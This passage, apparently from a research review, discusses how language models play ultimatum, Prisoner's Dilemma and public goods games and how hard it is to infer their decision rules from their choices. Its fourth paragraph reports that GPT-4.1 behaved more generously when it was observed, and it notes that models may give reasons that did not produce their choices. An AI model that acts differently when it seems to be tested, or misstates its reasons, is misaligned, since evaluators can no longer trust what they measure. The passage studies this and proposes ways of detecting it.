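The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. Participants found it no less appropriate for a model to refuse an offer than for a person. They also thought it more acceptable to refuse a model's offer than a person's, but only when the offer gave the recipient more than half. Perhaps they distrusted unusual generosity from a machine. Participants were judging imagined decisions, and people might react differently with their own money at stake.

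### What behaviour can reveal about a decision rule

Different decision rules often lead to the same choices. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player, a utilitarian and a satisficer content with 3 points would all keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. An experimenter can tell them apart only by changing the payoffs, announcing the last round or having the partner defect.

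Language-model agents may not follow any of the standard strategies for repeated games. Han and colleagues compared every game with four of these strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and repeat a move after a good result but change it after a bad one. When at least one payoff was larger than 1, 54 per cent of Qwen's games fitted exactly one of the four strategies, compared with 3.5 per cent of Claude Haiku's. A trained classifier could name the most similar strategy, but about 95 per cent of the games it labelled tit-for-tat did not exactly fit any of the four.

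A model may also recall what it has read about a famous game instead of working out what to do. Affonso replaced the action names with arbitrary letters, but the Prisoner's Dilemma kept the payoffs from Axelrod's famous tournaments (5, 3, 1 and 0), which a model might recognise. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in public goods games. They gave more when the game had no fixed end, as theory suggests, but did not give less in the last round of a game with a known end. Teo concludes that they respond to the type of game and do not calculate from the current round. Gemini 3 Pro did change its behaviour in the last round, but it could also have learned that from a textbook.

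A model may justify a choice with reasons that did not produce it, so asking for its reasons does not establish how it chose. Tests can also influence the behaviour they are meant to measure. GPT-4.1 contributed more than it expected from others only when the others could see its contribution and two anchors set an example. If a model behaves better when it seems to be observed, it may also do so whenever a prompt looks like an experiment.

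Unfamiliar games can rule out some of these explanations. The harmony game can show whether a model understands the payoffs. A game in which the action called "cooperate" makes everyone worse off can show whether the model chooses by the outcome or only by the label. Tennant's utilitarian models failed that test. Researchers would have to check for awareness of being tested by comparing a model's choices in such games with its conduct in ordinary work, where a chance to exploit someone arises without any mention of players, rounds or payoffs.
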